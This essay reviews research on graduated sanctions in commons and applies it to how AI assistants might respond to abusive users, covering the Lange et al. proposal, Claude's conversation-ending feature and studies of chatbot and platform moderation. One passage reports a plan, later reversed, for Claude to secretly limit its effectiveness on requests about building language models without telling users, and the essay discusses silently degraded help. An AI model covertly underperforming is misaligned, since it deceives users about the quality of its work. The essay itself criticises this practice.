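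Another experiment raises a problem for rewarding monitors, as the Japanese villages did with sake. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* tested what happens when punishers profit from punishing. One of its games had 668 people and twelve rounds. Some players divided money, and others could take money away from them, in some rounds earning a bonus for doing so. The bonus undermined cooperation, probably because a penalty no longer clearly signals disapproval when the punisher gains from it. Farmers and villagers may have avoided this problem because they knew their monitors personally and could replace the greedy ones.

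Paterson (2023) tested all eight principles at once in a thesis that used an adapted version of the board game Catan. The shared resource almost always collapsed when groups played without the principles, but not when the principles were part of the rules. Only three groups took part, and testing all the principles together can't show whether the graduated penalties contributed anything.

### Monitoring trials in six countries

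The best field experiments have tested monitoring, not penalties. Most earlier field studies looked at communities that had chosen to monitor, and these may have been better organised than the rest. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, dealt with this by choosing communities at random. With help from charities and governments, they introduced monitoring in 400 communities in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, and compared them with 347 others.

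The resource was forest in three countries and water in the other three. Purohit's research brief of the same title describes how the schemes worked. In every country except China, they began with community workshops. The schemes trained and paid monitors, who checked the forest or water for at least a year and reported what they found. Their neighbours heard the results at meetings or read them on fliers, and in most countries the reports also went to whoever managed the resource.

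In five of the six countries, at least 80 per cent of the communities carried out monitoring in every quarter. The exception was Brazil, where the organisations running the scheme had less of a presence and the equipment for measuring groundwater did not work in every village. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* adds that villages were less likely to take part if their leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate.

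Overall, monitoring reduced the use or degradation of the resource by a modest amount. People also knew more about the resource and were more satisfied with it. The effects were greatest where overuse had been worst. But monitoring did not consistently increase people's willingness to protect the resource, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

The schemes added no new penalties, so they tested principle 4 without adding principle 5. They show that monitoring can do some good even when outsiders introduce it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to borrow a single principle. But the monitors were community members who reported to their neighbours, so the outsiders also introduced accountability. Since the trials lasted only 12 to 15 months, nobody knows whether the monitoring would have continued once the payments stopped.

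### The rule books of 24 old commons

If graduated sanctions were essential, commons that lasted for centuries should have had many of them. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) looked for them in the written rules of ten Dutch, seven Spanish and seven English commons. They meant to include only commons that had lasted at least 180 years, but the English ones in their table averaged about 154.

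Some commons clearly did have graduated sanctions. In 1621, the Dutch commons of Exel set a fine of 6 stuivers (small coins) per sheep for keeping too many, doubled it for a second offence, and left the third penalty open. In 1806, the commons of Raalterwoold fined people 2 guilders for collecting manure illegally, 6 for a second offence, and 12 for each later one.

But such rules were rare:

| Share of rules | Netherlands | Spain | England |
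|---|---|---|---|
| With any penalty | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| With a graduated penalty | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| With a differentiated penalty | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

De Moor and colleagues do not make entirely clear whether the lower two rows are shares of all rules or only of rules with a penalty. Even on the reading more favourable to Ostrom, only about one in six Dutch rules with a penalty had a graduated one.

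More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried no penalty. De Moor and colleagues attribute this to self-government. Dutch users met to make the rules, checked on one another and punished offenders themselves. Spanish users took part in the village council that regulated the commons. In England, the manor court was in charge, although commoners could sit on its juries. People who helped write a rule may have understood the reasons for it and needed less threat of punishment to follow it.

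This would support Ostrom's third principle and weaken the case for her fifth. But the three countries differed in much more than self-government, including in the kinds of records they kept. The Dutch books mix rules with the minutes of meetings, while the English rules come from court records, where one would expect to find penalties.

The figures also count less against Ostrom than they seem to, because De Moor and colleagues define graduated sanctions more narrowly than Cox and colleagues did. They put a penalty in a separate "differentiated" category if it varied with the circumstances of the offence or the status of the offender, such as a fine that was higher at night than by day. Cox and colleagues counted penalties as graduated if they depended on the "seriousness and context" of the offence, which would presumably cover many of these. On that definition, the Spanish share could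 be as high as 0.28 instead of 0.01. Not every differentiated penalty fits Ostrom's idea, though. In 1704, Raalterwoold made officials who failed to report an offence pay four times the offender's fine, which has more to do with keeping monitors honest than with leniency towards first-time offenders.

The two studies also differ in that Cox and colleagues asked whether a commons had graduated sanctions, while De Moor and colleagues asked how many of its rules carried them. A commons might need a rising scale only for the few offences that mattered most. Coevorden, the Dutch commons with the most graduated sanctions, had 99, and a quarter of them dealt with three problems that could quickly endanger crops or livestock: unbranded horses, badly buried animals, and neglected fences and ditches. In 1617, for example, the owner of an unbranded animal paid one daalder (a silver coin), then another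 if he had still not branded it eight days later, and after that he lost the animal.

Dutch commoners likewise attached penalties more often to rules about resources that could not grow back. The odds of a penalty were about 2.4 times as high for rules about things dug from the ground.

De Moor and colleagues chose commons that had lasted, so they can't say whether commons with more graduated sanctions were less likely to collapse than similar ones with fewer. Ostrom's original cases had the same limitation. But De Moor and colleagues' cases do show that a commons could survive for a very long time with few or no rising penalties in its rules. This is evidence that graduated sanctions aren't necessary, though they might still be useful.

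### Did people follow the written scale?

Ostrom's defenders could reply that written rules don't show how gently people treated offenders in practice. The guards at Castellón fined offenders far less than the rules allowed. De Moor and colleagues accept that they could study only formal sanctions, because informal ones rarely appear in the archives. Some villages may also have managed with very little punishment. In one district of Zimbabwe that Cox and colleagues discuss, people preferred to spend their time negotiating agreement, and the village that seemed to manage its water best was also known for its cheerful social events.

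This reply is partly right, since a count of written rules must miss some leniency. But lenient sanctions are not necessarily graduated. A village that fined everybody three pennies, however often they offended, would be lenient without having graduated sanctions. Castellón's low fines show leniency, but they don't show that repeat offenders paid more. Written rules can also make sanctions look more graduated than they were in practice. All three communities in Maharashtra had a graduated scale in their rules, but two of them did not strictly apply it.

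To settle whether graduated sanctions make a commons last, historians would need records of the fines people actually paid, from commons that failed as well as ones that lasted. The records would have to cover enough years to compare a person's first fine with their fourth.

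## How would an AI assistant distance, discourage and disengage?

Lange and colleagues proposed that AI assistants should respond to misconduct by degrees. They had no records of fines to draw on, so they started from what people expect of their friends. They define accountability as the ways people judge and sanction one another for falling short of moral standards. A friend may hold you to account for how you look after yourself, how you treat them, and how you treat everybody else.

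They think each of these has a counterpart in a chat. One is harm to the user, who may suffer if an assistant never remarks on their heavy drinking, as a friend would have done to try to prevent that harm. The other two are abusive habits that users carry over into how they treat people, and harm to outsiders, such as the person depicted in a pornographic deepfake.

Few people would dispute the moral claim that accountability belongs in a good friendship. The paper also predicts that a lack of accountability in chats with assistants harms people, but it offers little evidence for this. It cites one study in which voice assistants shaped what families expected of communication, and another in which a model's answers varied with the user's politeness. Neither shows that people who abuse an assistant go on to treat other people worse. The paper's "normative rather than empirical" rationale covers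 only the gradual approach, and its case for having sanctions at all depends partly on empirical claims.

The argument about third parties is the most secure, because an assistant should refuse to make the deepfake even if it is nothing like a friend. But accountability doesn't add much here, since the harm to the victim is already reason enough to refuse. It adds more when a user is insulting, because the assistant then has no harmful output to withhold.

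Lange and colleagues also accept that a person can be held accountable for breaking a norm only if they were responsible for breaking it. This condition is hard to meet for an assistant that sees only text, because the person typing the insults may be a bully, a twelve-year-old, or somebody having a psychotic episode. Lange and colleagues suggest that an assistant can respond to patterns and cues without explicit evidence of what the user intended, but the assistant can't tell from a pattern of insults which of these people is typing.

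### Three responses in no fixed order

*Distancing* is for users who are offensive or who show signs of unhealthy attachment to the assistant. The assistant may take a cooler tone with both, and may give only basic help to a user who is disrespectful or uncooperative. The change is meant to signal that the user has crossed a moral boundary.

When a user asks how to carry out an acid attack, the assistant *discourages* them by trying to talk them out of it.

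*Disengaging* ranges from refusing a request to ignoring it. If a user asks for advice on cheating in an exam, the assistant might refuse. If the requests become more inappropriate, it might start ignoring them.

The examples Lange and colleagues give don't put distancing, discouraging and disengaging on a scale of increasing severity, although they once call them "three levels". The assistant refuses the exam cheat and discourages the would-be acid attacker, though an acid attack is far worse. Presumably it would also refuse to explain the attack, in which case discouraging is something it does while refusing rather than a step before it.

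Lange and colleagues generally advise starting gently, with distancing or soft discouragement, and they describe disengaging as stricter than distancing. They don't fix a sequence or assign each response to a particular risk. They think a more serious or less ambiguous violation justifies a stronger response, so the assistant need not start with a mild reply when someone asks about acid in the first message.

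They also don't specify which norms the assistant should enforce. They want a minimal set, which they expect to vary with culture and context, and they take no position on whether to demand more or how to weigh the norms against users' autonomy. An impatient user might get a more patient reply where people value showing emotion, and a more neutral one where people expect restraint. Choosing norms is harder for general-purpose assistants because they have no settled role. A tutoring program can use classroom standards, but a general-purpose chatbot may help someone fix their code and then discuss their divorce.

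Lange and colleagues say that setting the thresholds will take empirical work. A developer building the scheme now would therefore have to decide, among other things, how many insults count as a pattern.

### One conversation, step by step

Here is an invented example of how an assistant might apply the scheme. A user has to send her manager twelve monthly sales spreadsheets by five o'clock, and she asks an assistant for a script to combine them. The script crashes because the March file has a column called "Total" where the others have "Amount".

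**Ordinary help.** The user writes that the script and the assistant are garbage. The assistant admits that it should have allowed for different column names, corrects the script and offers to check the other files. It withholds no help, because one outburst over the assistant's own mistake is not a pattern of abuse.

**Distancing.** The new script runs but sorts the dates wrongly. In her next three messages, the user describes the problem and calls the assistant increasingly unpleasant names. It replies: "The March dates are text, so they sort alphabetically. Replacing line 14 with the line below will fix that. I'll stick to the code from here." The fix is complete, but the assistant leaves out the sympathy about her deadline and the offer to look for other problems that it would have given a polite user.

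**Discouraging.** When the insults continue, the assistant writes, "My first two scripts were wrong, and I know you're short of time. The insults aren't helping us finish. What is still failing?" It withholds no more than before, but it now comments on her behaviour. It could just as well have made this comment before changing its tone.

**Disengaging.** When the script finally works, she stays and orders the assistant to write a page explaining why it is worthless. The assistant declines but offers to keep helping with the spreadsheets. It ignores the order when she repeats it, but still answers when she asks how to add a column of averages.

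The assistant could disengage here only because she eventually asked for something it could refuse. Most of her insulting messages also contained a reasonable request, such as fixing the dates. Refusing to touch the code until she was civil would have meant withholding legitimate help as a punishment. Lange and colleagues seem reluctant to go that far, since their disrespectful user still gets basic assistance. An assistant following their scheme can therefore do little more about plain insults than change its tone, stop offering help beyond the basics and comment on the user's conduct.

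If she had asked at any point for a program to wipe her manager's laptop, the assistant should have refused immediately, however politely she put it. It is less clear how the assistant should have responded if she had apologised. In the villages near Mount Fuji, an apology and a bottle or two of sake got an offender his tools back. The paper describes how an assistant might escalate but not how a user returns to good standing. A designer would have to decide whether an apology restores the friendly tone, and whether a fourth apology should count for as much as the first.

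### How Claude came to end conversations

Anthropic has gone further than anything in the paper by letting some Claude models close chats in its consumer apps. They have been able to do this since August 2025, two months before Lange and colleagues published their proposal. Anthropic allows it only when a user explicitly asks or, as a last resort, when several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed and no hope remains of a productive exchange. It told Claude not to close a chat when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or somebody else.

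The user keeps all their other conversations and can open a new one immediately.

Anthropic let Claude end conversations mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare. Before releasing Opus 4, it studied the model's apparent preferences. The model showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress when real users sought harmful content. It also tended to end harmful simulated conversations when it could. Most of this behaviour appeared when users persisted after Claude had repeatedly refused and tried to change the subject.

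The two purposes favour different designs. To hold users to account, the assistant has to make them understand what they did wrong, which closing the chat without an explanation would do poorly. If the aim is to spare the model, it doesn't matter much whether the user learns anything, and distancing would be a weak remedy because a model that has adopted a neutral tone still receives every insult. Concern for the model alone would seem to favour letting it leave early, but Anthropic made leaving the last resort because it was also weighing the interests of users.

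Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never see Claude end a conversation. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that its writer tried to trigger the feature, but Claude kept chatting. One attempt can't show how often the feature works, but the result fits Anthropic's description of a tool for extreme cases.

Anthropic has since changed what it tells Claude about abusive users. Some of these instructions are in the system prompt, text that the company places before every conversation in its apps. In November 2025, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 allowed the model to insist on "kindness and dignity" and not to apologise to users who insulted it (Willison, 2025). By June 2026, Anthropic was telling Claude to remain polite if a user became abusive and to give a single warning before ending the conversation, which is a short scale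 of graduated sanctions.

The scale then disappeared from the published prompt. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, no longer mentions ending chats. It tells Claude not to become "increasingly submissive" when a user is abusive, to acknowledge what went wrong and to stay on the problem. The goal is "steady, honest helpfulness". Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), updated on 9 November, uses the same wording on abuse.

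Claude can probably still end conversations, though. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) noticed the deletion and asked Fable 5.1 about it. According to its answer, it had further instructions outside the published prompt, and it should try several times to redirect an abusive user, then warn clearly that the chat may end, and close it only if the abuse continues. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but this answer closely matches the rules Anthropic announced in 2025.

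In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that "some Claude models" can end conversations with abusive users, and that Claude should be able to set boundaries in interactions it finds distressing. *Fable and Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, comments on the system card (the report on a model's testing) for two models released in June 2026. It reports that when Anthropic interviewed Claude Mythos 5 about its welfare, the model wanted, among other things, to be able to end interactions with abusive users. The post notes that the model already can.

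In late 2026, users can read that Claude should stay helpful when they abuse it, but they can no longer learn from the published prompt when Claude will leave the conversation. This is odd for a sanction that is supposed to influence behaviour, and it differs from Castellón, where a farmer could know the rule about taking water out of turn before he broke it.

Anthropic's current approach also differs from the paper's in the middle of the scale. A model that keeps helping steadily with the problem is doing nearly the opposite of distancing. The closest thing to distancing in the prompts is Anthropic's guidance to Claude that shorter replies are safer if a conversation "feels risky or off". But Anthropic's stated reason is that a short reply is less likely to cause harm, and it doesn't describe the shortness as a message to the user.

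### Harmful requests and the record of a chat

Claude's instructions do call for escalation when a user makes harmful requests. Once Claude has refused something for child safety reasons, Anthropic requires it to treat every later request in that conversation with extreme caution. Claude might answer a question about how to befriend a shy child at the start of a chat but refuse the same question later because of what the user asked in between. Likewise, Fable 5.1's copyright instructions require a model that has declined to reproduce a song to keep declining narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation.

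Anthropic applies similar reasoning to weapons in its instructions for Opus 5. It tells the model to judge the conversation as a whole, and to stop if the pieces amount to a weapons design, even if each step seemed small. Having already helped does not authorise Claude to continue.

In all these cases, the user's record within the chat affects what Claude does next, as a repeat offender's record affects the penalty under graduated sanctions. But Claude becomes more cautious because an earlier request is evidence of what the later ones are for, whether or not the user deserves a penalty.

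The difference affects how much the assistant explains. When Fable 5.1 declines a request for child-safety reasons, Anthropic wants it to state the principle but not which words or cues made it suspicious, since that would teach the user how to rephrase the request. Holding a user to account normally calls for being as specific as possible about what they did. The assistant can be specific about insults, because a user who learns which words were offensive and avoids them has done what the assistant wanted.

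### A tool that belongs to the user

OpenAI started from a different idea of an assistant, describing it in the April 2025 version of its guidelines for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". OpenAI gives as many instructions as possible the lowest level of authority so that users can override them, and says this is partly to avoid being paternalistic. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing.

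On this view, the assistant's manner is largely for the user to choose. Lange and colleagues would let the assistant change its manner in response to what the user has done, even if the user objects. The two approaches agree about acid attacks, since OpenAI also has rules against serious harm that no user can override. They differ over a user who is merely foul-mouthed and wants help with a spreadsheet.

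OpenAI also expects that developers who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. If that is right, a company whose assistant turns cold towards rude customers, of whom there are many, may lose them to a company whose assistant doesn't. This gives companies a commercial reason to reserve sanctions for extreme cases, whatever they think of the ethics.

Keeling, Manzini and McCroskery work at Google or Google DeepMind, but their paper with Lange is a research proposal and describes no Google product.

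### Is a cooler tone a hidden punishment?

In the invented conversation, the assistant told the user that it would stick to the code. A cooler tone can hardly signal that someone has crossed a boundary if they don't notice it. If the assistant had simply become curt, the user might have taken this for a punishment, a software fault, or the way it always writes. Anthropic tells Fable 5.1 to keep all its replies brief, so polite users get short answers too.

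Silently reducing the quality of help would be worse than doing so openly, because a user who doesn't know that the assistant is holding back may spend the afternoon trying to repair bad code instead of going elsewhere.

Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that Anthropic had disclosed, in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests related to building advanced language models. It did not plan to notify the affected users. After what Willison called "a huge outcry" in June 2026, Anthropic apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model instead.

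These users had not abused anyone, and most people would probably mind a curt reply less than secretly worse code. The episode is still a warning to anyone designing an assistant to distance itself from users. Anthropic had a reason for the restriction and had disclosed it in a public document, but people objected because they wouldn't be able to tell when it was being applied to them.

Askell and Carlsmith's standard would answer most of this objection. If Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It should be open about not helping, but it doesn't have to give its reasons. They also fault Claude for giving a watered-down answer without telling the user why.

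Under that standard, an assistant could become less chatty without announcing it, as people do, if it answered honestly when the user asked what had changed. But it could not stop testing its code without telling the user. Lange and colleagues recommend brief explanations where possible, because a sudden change might jar the user. When the assistant offers "lower-level support", honesty is a stronger reason to explain, so "where possible" seems too weak.

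### Users in distress

Someone who hasn't slept for two nights and is thinking about suicide may swear at an assistant for suggesting a helpline. An assistant that treats the swearing as misconduct could withdraw when that person urgently needs help.

Lange and colleagues warn against "simplistic disengagement" in morally complex situations, and their condition about responsibility would excuse many people in crisis. But in one example, they list signs of unhealthy attachment alongside offensive language as grounds for a cooler tone. A lonely person who has come to depend on an assistant has wronged nobody, and would probably feel the change more than a bully would.

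An assistant can deal with dependence more gently, by not encouraging the attachment while remaining warm towards the person. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to continue giving emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. Anthropic also told Claude in its June 2026 prompt never to ask anyone to keep talking to it.

Anthropic has set several limits on withdrawing from users at risk, besides the ban on closing the chat. If someone mentions suicidal thoughts, Anthropic wants Claude to respond with compassion and point them towards helplines, professionals, friends or family. Its instructions for Opus 5 put the wellbeing of a person in distress ahead of completing the task. Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should always give basic safety information or refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the business running the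 app has told it not to discuss the subject. An assistant could follow all three with a user who is insulting it.

These limits help only if the assistant recognises the risk. A user who has sent only insults may not have mentioned suicide yet, and can't mention it in a chat that Claude has closed. The word "imminent" also excludes many people who are miserable but in no immediate danger.

A good reason for an assistant to withdraw gradually is that each attempt to redirect the conversation gives the user another chance to say what is wrong and gives the assistant more information. A light first penalty had a similar advantage in the villages Ostrom studied, though the monitors there usually knew the offender and could see whether his crops were failing.

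### Is it paternalistic?

Lange and colleagues concede that discouraging is more paternalistic than distancing or disengaging. Askell and Carlsmith write that people often find paternalism and moralising disrespectful, and they don't want Claude to lecture users who haven't asked for ethical guidance.

The force of the paternalism objection depends on whom the assistant is trying to protect. Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. Telling an adult that they drink too much is plainly paternalistic, but refusing to help with an acid attack isn't, because it protects the victim. Objecting to insults falls somewhere in between. If the assistant objects to protect itself, it is no more paternalistic than a shop worker who asks a customer to stop shouting. If it objects so that the user won't become someone who bullies other people, it is partly paternalistic, because it is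 trying to improve the user's character as well as protect those people.

Lange and colleagues could answer that friends often criticise one another, and that we would think less of a friend who said nothing while we drank ourselves ill. That is true, but people choose their friends and can criticise them in return. A friend also knows whether you are drinking because of a wedding or a divorce. Someone who opens a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet has not asked for a friend, and the chatbot's standards come from a company that applies them to millions of other people.

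A designer who wanted to discourage abuse with as little paternalism as possible would have the assistant comment once, on the task rather than the user's character. For example, the assistant could say "The insults aren't helping us finish," as a colleague might. Saying "You should think about how you treat others" would be a judgment of the user's character, and the assistant barely knows the user after a forty-minute conversation.

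Lange and colleagues also hope the user will reflect and behave better with other people. Many people might forgive the lecture if a few words from an assistant could reliably achieve this, but if the words only make an angry user angrier, the assistant has been condescending without doing any good.

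## Do escalating replies change how abusive users behave?

No published study appears to have tested whether abusive users behave better when an assistant distances itself from them, discourages them and finally disengages. Experiments in which one person talks to a chatbot have measured reactions to single replies, without any escalation. Other research has measured how people react to escalating penalties on online platforms, such as warnings, suspensions and bans, but platforms can take away an audience or an account, which matters more to most people than a cooler tone.

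### Changing the subject on Alexa

*Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) provides the most direct evidence on replies. The researchers had built a chatbot for an Amazon competition, and it sometimes answered people who said "let's chat" to an Alexa device between May and August 2020. When a user said something offensive, the bot chose one kind of reply and used it for the rest of the conversation. It could politely avoid the topic, ask why the user had said that, point out that the remark was inappropriate, or sympathise with the user's wish to talk about it. In some versions it then changed the subject, for example by asking who the user's favourite musician was.

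The table gives the three outcomes they measured. The last column covers only conversations in which the user did not offend again.

| Reply | Users who offended again | Turns until the next offence | Turns until the end, if no further offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 91.8% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Asking why | 95.2% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Avoidance, new subject | 46.6% | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| Avoidance with the user's name, new subject | 40.6% | 8.6 | 16.3 |
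| Rebuke, new subject | 47.1% | 6.8 | 12.3 |
| Empathy, new subject | 43.2% | 6.7 | 13.1 |

Changing the subject accounted for nearly all of the improvement. When the bot only avoided the topic, almost everyone either offended again in the next turn or left. When it also asked about musicians, more than half never offended again, and those users chatted for about 13 more turns.

Empathy did slightly better than rebuke. Li and colleagues had expected this because an earlier laboratory study found that empathetic replies encourage emotions that reduce aggression. A simpler explanation may be that the empathetic replies gave users little to argue with, whereas a rebuke invites people to defend themselves. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, and the empathetic bot told users that it would discuss the topic if it could and was sorry to disappoint them. But the two replies were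 less than four percentage points apart. Empathy did 3.5 points better than simply avoiding the remark and changing the subject, a difference that was statistically significant only before correcting for the number of comparisons. The bot also changed the subject whenever it used empathy or rebuke, so the effect of either alone is unknown.

The results for asking why cast doubt on part of Lange and colleagues' second response, discouraging, which includes prompting users to reflect. Li and colleagues had hoped the question would prompt reflection, but users mostly repeated the abuse. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), an earlier paper about an Alexa competition bot, reported that adding the user's name made this worse, perhaps because people felt singled out. In the 2021 results, however, about 95 per cent offended again with or without the name.

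People's opinions of a reply are a poor guide to its effects. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked crowd workers to rate how appropriate various replies to abuse were, and polite refusal consistently scored highly. On Alexa, however, a polite refusal to discuss the topic failed nine times out of ten when used on its own.

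The experiment is dated in one respect, because the bot used scripted replies and its users were chatting for fun. Someone trying to finish a spreadsheet by a deadline would not welcome a question about musicians, so the nearest equivalent for a modern assistant is probably to return to the task and ask what is still failing. The experiment also did not test escalation, since the bot used the same strategy throughout a conversation. Li and colleagues wanted to test "love-withdrawal", a parenting technique that resembles distancing, but the competition required them to keep customers satisfied.

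### Refusals and apologies from language models

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, looked at what users wrote after language models refused or apologised. They analysed 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, collected in 2023, mostly from a website where people try out and compare models. They used a word list and a separate content classifier to flag hostile messages.

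Users' messages were more often hostile after an apology or a refusal. The word list flagged 3.16 per cent of users' next messages after an apology, compared with 1.66 per cent after other replies. After a refusal, the odds of a hostile message were about twice as high, allowing for factors such as conversation length. When Zeng and colleagues took account of whether the user's previous message had been hostile, the odds were still 1.7 times as high after a refusal and 1.25 times as high after an apology.

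These figures don't show that refusing makes people hostile. Many users of the site were asking for explicit material or trying to get round the models' safety rules, and such people are probably more likely both to be refused and to swear. The word list was also crude. When Zeng and colleagues had another model check samples of the flagged messages, it confirmed only 30 per cent of the supposed insults. But the content classifier gave similar results for refusals and apologies, so the pattern is less likely to be just an error in the word list.

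Two other findings suggest that a good deal of abuse comes from frustration. In conversations of at least twelve turns, the share of messages flagged for swearing, insults, threats or hateful language rose from 0.53 per cent in the second turn to 1.25 per cent in the twelfth. More than half of the genuine apologies that Zeng and colleagues checked deflected the problem without solving it. They recommend that a model that detects it is apologising this way should give a better answer instead of apologising again. If they are right, an assistant that responds to insults by helping less could make matters worse.

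*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes chatbots, built on language models, that talked with people about toxic comments they had posted online. About a fifth of the conversations involved trolling or hostility, and the bots usually replied calmly and kept encouraging the person to reflect. Sometimes this brought people back to the discussion, but many gave up and left.

The chatbot's approach seems to have mattered. Hostility appeared in 29 per cent of conversations with a first set of approaches, including one based on norms, and in 11 per cent with a second set, including a more conversational one. The share of conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12 to 34 per cent. The two sets ran in separate waves, so the participants may also have differed. Expressing regret to a chatbot also does not show that a user will post fewer toxic comments afterwards.

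### What current assistants do under abuse

Today's models already withdraw in several ways. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models harmless tasks, such as coding or planning, in English and Chinese. Over five messages, a scripted user went from a polite request through frustration and insults to sustained abuse. Each model had this kind of conversation 48 times in July 2026.

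By the fifth message, the models' behaviour had diverged:

- **Gemini 3.1 Pro** announced in 24 of the 48 conversations that it was finished, without offering a way to resume. It never commented on how the user was treating it.
- **Claude Fable 5** never did this. It stepped back in 42 conversations, objected to the user's tone in 47 and said in all 48 that it was still available, but it did visible work on a task in only 7.
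- **Grok 4.5** also remained available every time, and did some work in 44.

None of the eight models announced an unconditional end to a conversation in the first three messages. They did so in 4 of 384 conversations at the fourth message and in 62 at the fifth. The users' messages were getting worse, so the models may have been reacting to the latest insult rather than to the user's record, even though the pattern looks like graduated sanctions.

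Guey and colleagues used no system prompt, so the same models may not behave this way in their companies' apps. They also judged milder forms of withdrawal less reliably than announced endings. The most important limitation for this question is that the user was a script, which sent its fifth message no matter how the model had answered the fourth, so the experiment can't show whether withdrawing calms people down.

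Companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners, often play along with abusive users rather than withdraw. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that they played along with about 45 per cent of users' harassing messages and 60 to 70 per cent of sexual and violent ones.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of what people do after an assistant closes a chat on them, although Claude has been able to do this since August 2025. Anthropic presumably has the records and could check whether these users return and whether they are any more polite.

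### Warnings and suspensions on platforms

Online platforms have much more experience with escalating penalties. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes how YouTube begins with a warning, then temporarily stops the offender from posting, and removes a channel that receives three strikes in 90 days. Facebook also starts with a warning, then imposes increasingly long restrictions. But the moderation professionals interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) thought that most platforms still gave every offender the same penalty, which was too harsh for people who meant well and too lenient for chronic offenders. This is the interviewees' judgment and not a measured result.

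*Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) found in an experiment that warning Twitter users about possible suspension temporarily reduced their hateful language, and the reduction was still detectable a week later. Warnings also don't necessarily drive users away. In a 2022 randomised trial on an online platform, researchers sent warnings to high-risk players and detected no drop in the number of days they used the platform (*Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users*, 2025).

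*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied two penalties on Facebook. An automated system scored comments for how likely they were to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the commenter. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly identical, so a sudden difference in what the commenters do next is probably due to the penalty.

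Deletion with a warning cut rule-breaking roughly in half. First-time offenders just below the threshold averaged 0.23 further hidden or deleted comments in the following week, and deletion reduced this by 0.12. The reduction lasted for the full four weeks of the study. People also commented less at first, but this effect was no longer detectable after three weeks. Many of them came back and behaved better, which is what a graduated sanction is meant to achieve.

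Repeat offenders also received a 24-hour suspension, and their rule-breaking fell by a similar amount. This shows that a somewhat harsher second penalty can work, but not that it needed to be harsher, because Facebook had no comparison group of repeat offenders who received only another warning. Hiding comments had no detectable effect on anyone's behaviour.

### Do longer suspensions teach people anything?

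The online gaming platform Roblox ran two experiments on the length of suspensions in the summer of 2024. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports the results for about 774,000 users aged 13 and over. In one experiment, Roblox suspended users for either one hour or one day after their first violation in a month. In the other, it suspended users for either one day or three days after their second violation in a month.

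People given longer suspensions were less likely to offend again, after both first and second offences. After a first offence, 27.0 per cent of those suspended for an hour offended again during the experiment, compared with 25.2 per cent of those suspended for a day. After a second offence, 47.2 per cent of those suspended for one day offended again, compared with 43.4 per cent of those suspended for three. The longer suspensions had little effect on how many days people played.

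The longer suspension's advantage was small and shrank with time, so it is weak evidence against starting gently. A week after a first offence, people given the longer suspension were 1.9 percentage points less likely to have offended again. After three weeks the gap was 1.2 points. In the experiment on second offences, it fell from 4.7 points to 2.9. If the longer suspension had taught people a lasting lesson, we would expect the gap to grow as the other group kept offending. Instead, the longer suspension seems mainly to have delayed the next offence by keeping some people out for longer. The comparison is a little rough, because only people suspended early in the experiment could be followed for three weeks.

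Gleason and colleagues conclude that longer suspensions work best on people with no previous violations, whose rate of reoffending fell by 12.6 per cent in relative terms, against 4.4 per cent for people with five or more. In absolute terms, however, reoffending fell by 1.6 percentage points in the first group (from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent) and by 1.8 points in the second (from 41.5 to 39.7). A day's suspension prevented or delayed reoffending in about the same share of each group, but far more of the frequent offenders reoffended despite it.

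Neither experiment tested escalation itself. To do that, Roblox would have had to give some people the same suspension every time and others a longer one each time, as van Klingeren and Buskens did with fixed and rising fines in their laboratory game. Gleason and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether punishing repeat offenders more severely works.

### Wikipedia's numbered warnings

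Wikipedia has the most explicit scale. Editors who find vandalism post warnings on the offender's talk page, in numbered levels that grow sterner. If the offender persists, an editor can ask an administrator to block the account. This escalation can move at about the pace of a chat. According to *WikiProject User warnings/Help:Everything*, editors need not wait before moving to the next level, so an offender could go through a series of warnings and be reported to the administrators within minutes.

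O'Reilly's *Issuing Warnings*, from a manual for Wikipedia editors, says that the primary purpose of warnings is "building a documented case" for a block, and advises editors not to expect a change of heart. Like the light first penalties in the villages Ostrom studied, the warnings help to sort offenders. They can be useful even if they never change anyone's behaviour, because they make the final penalty easier to justify.

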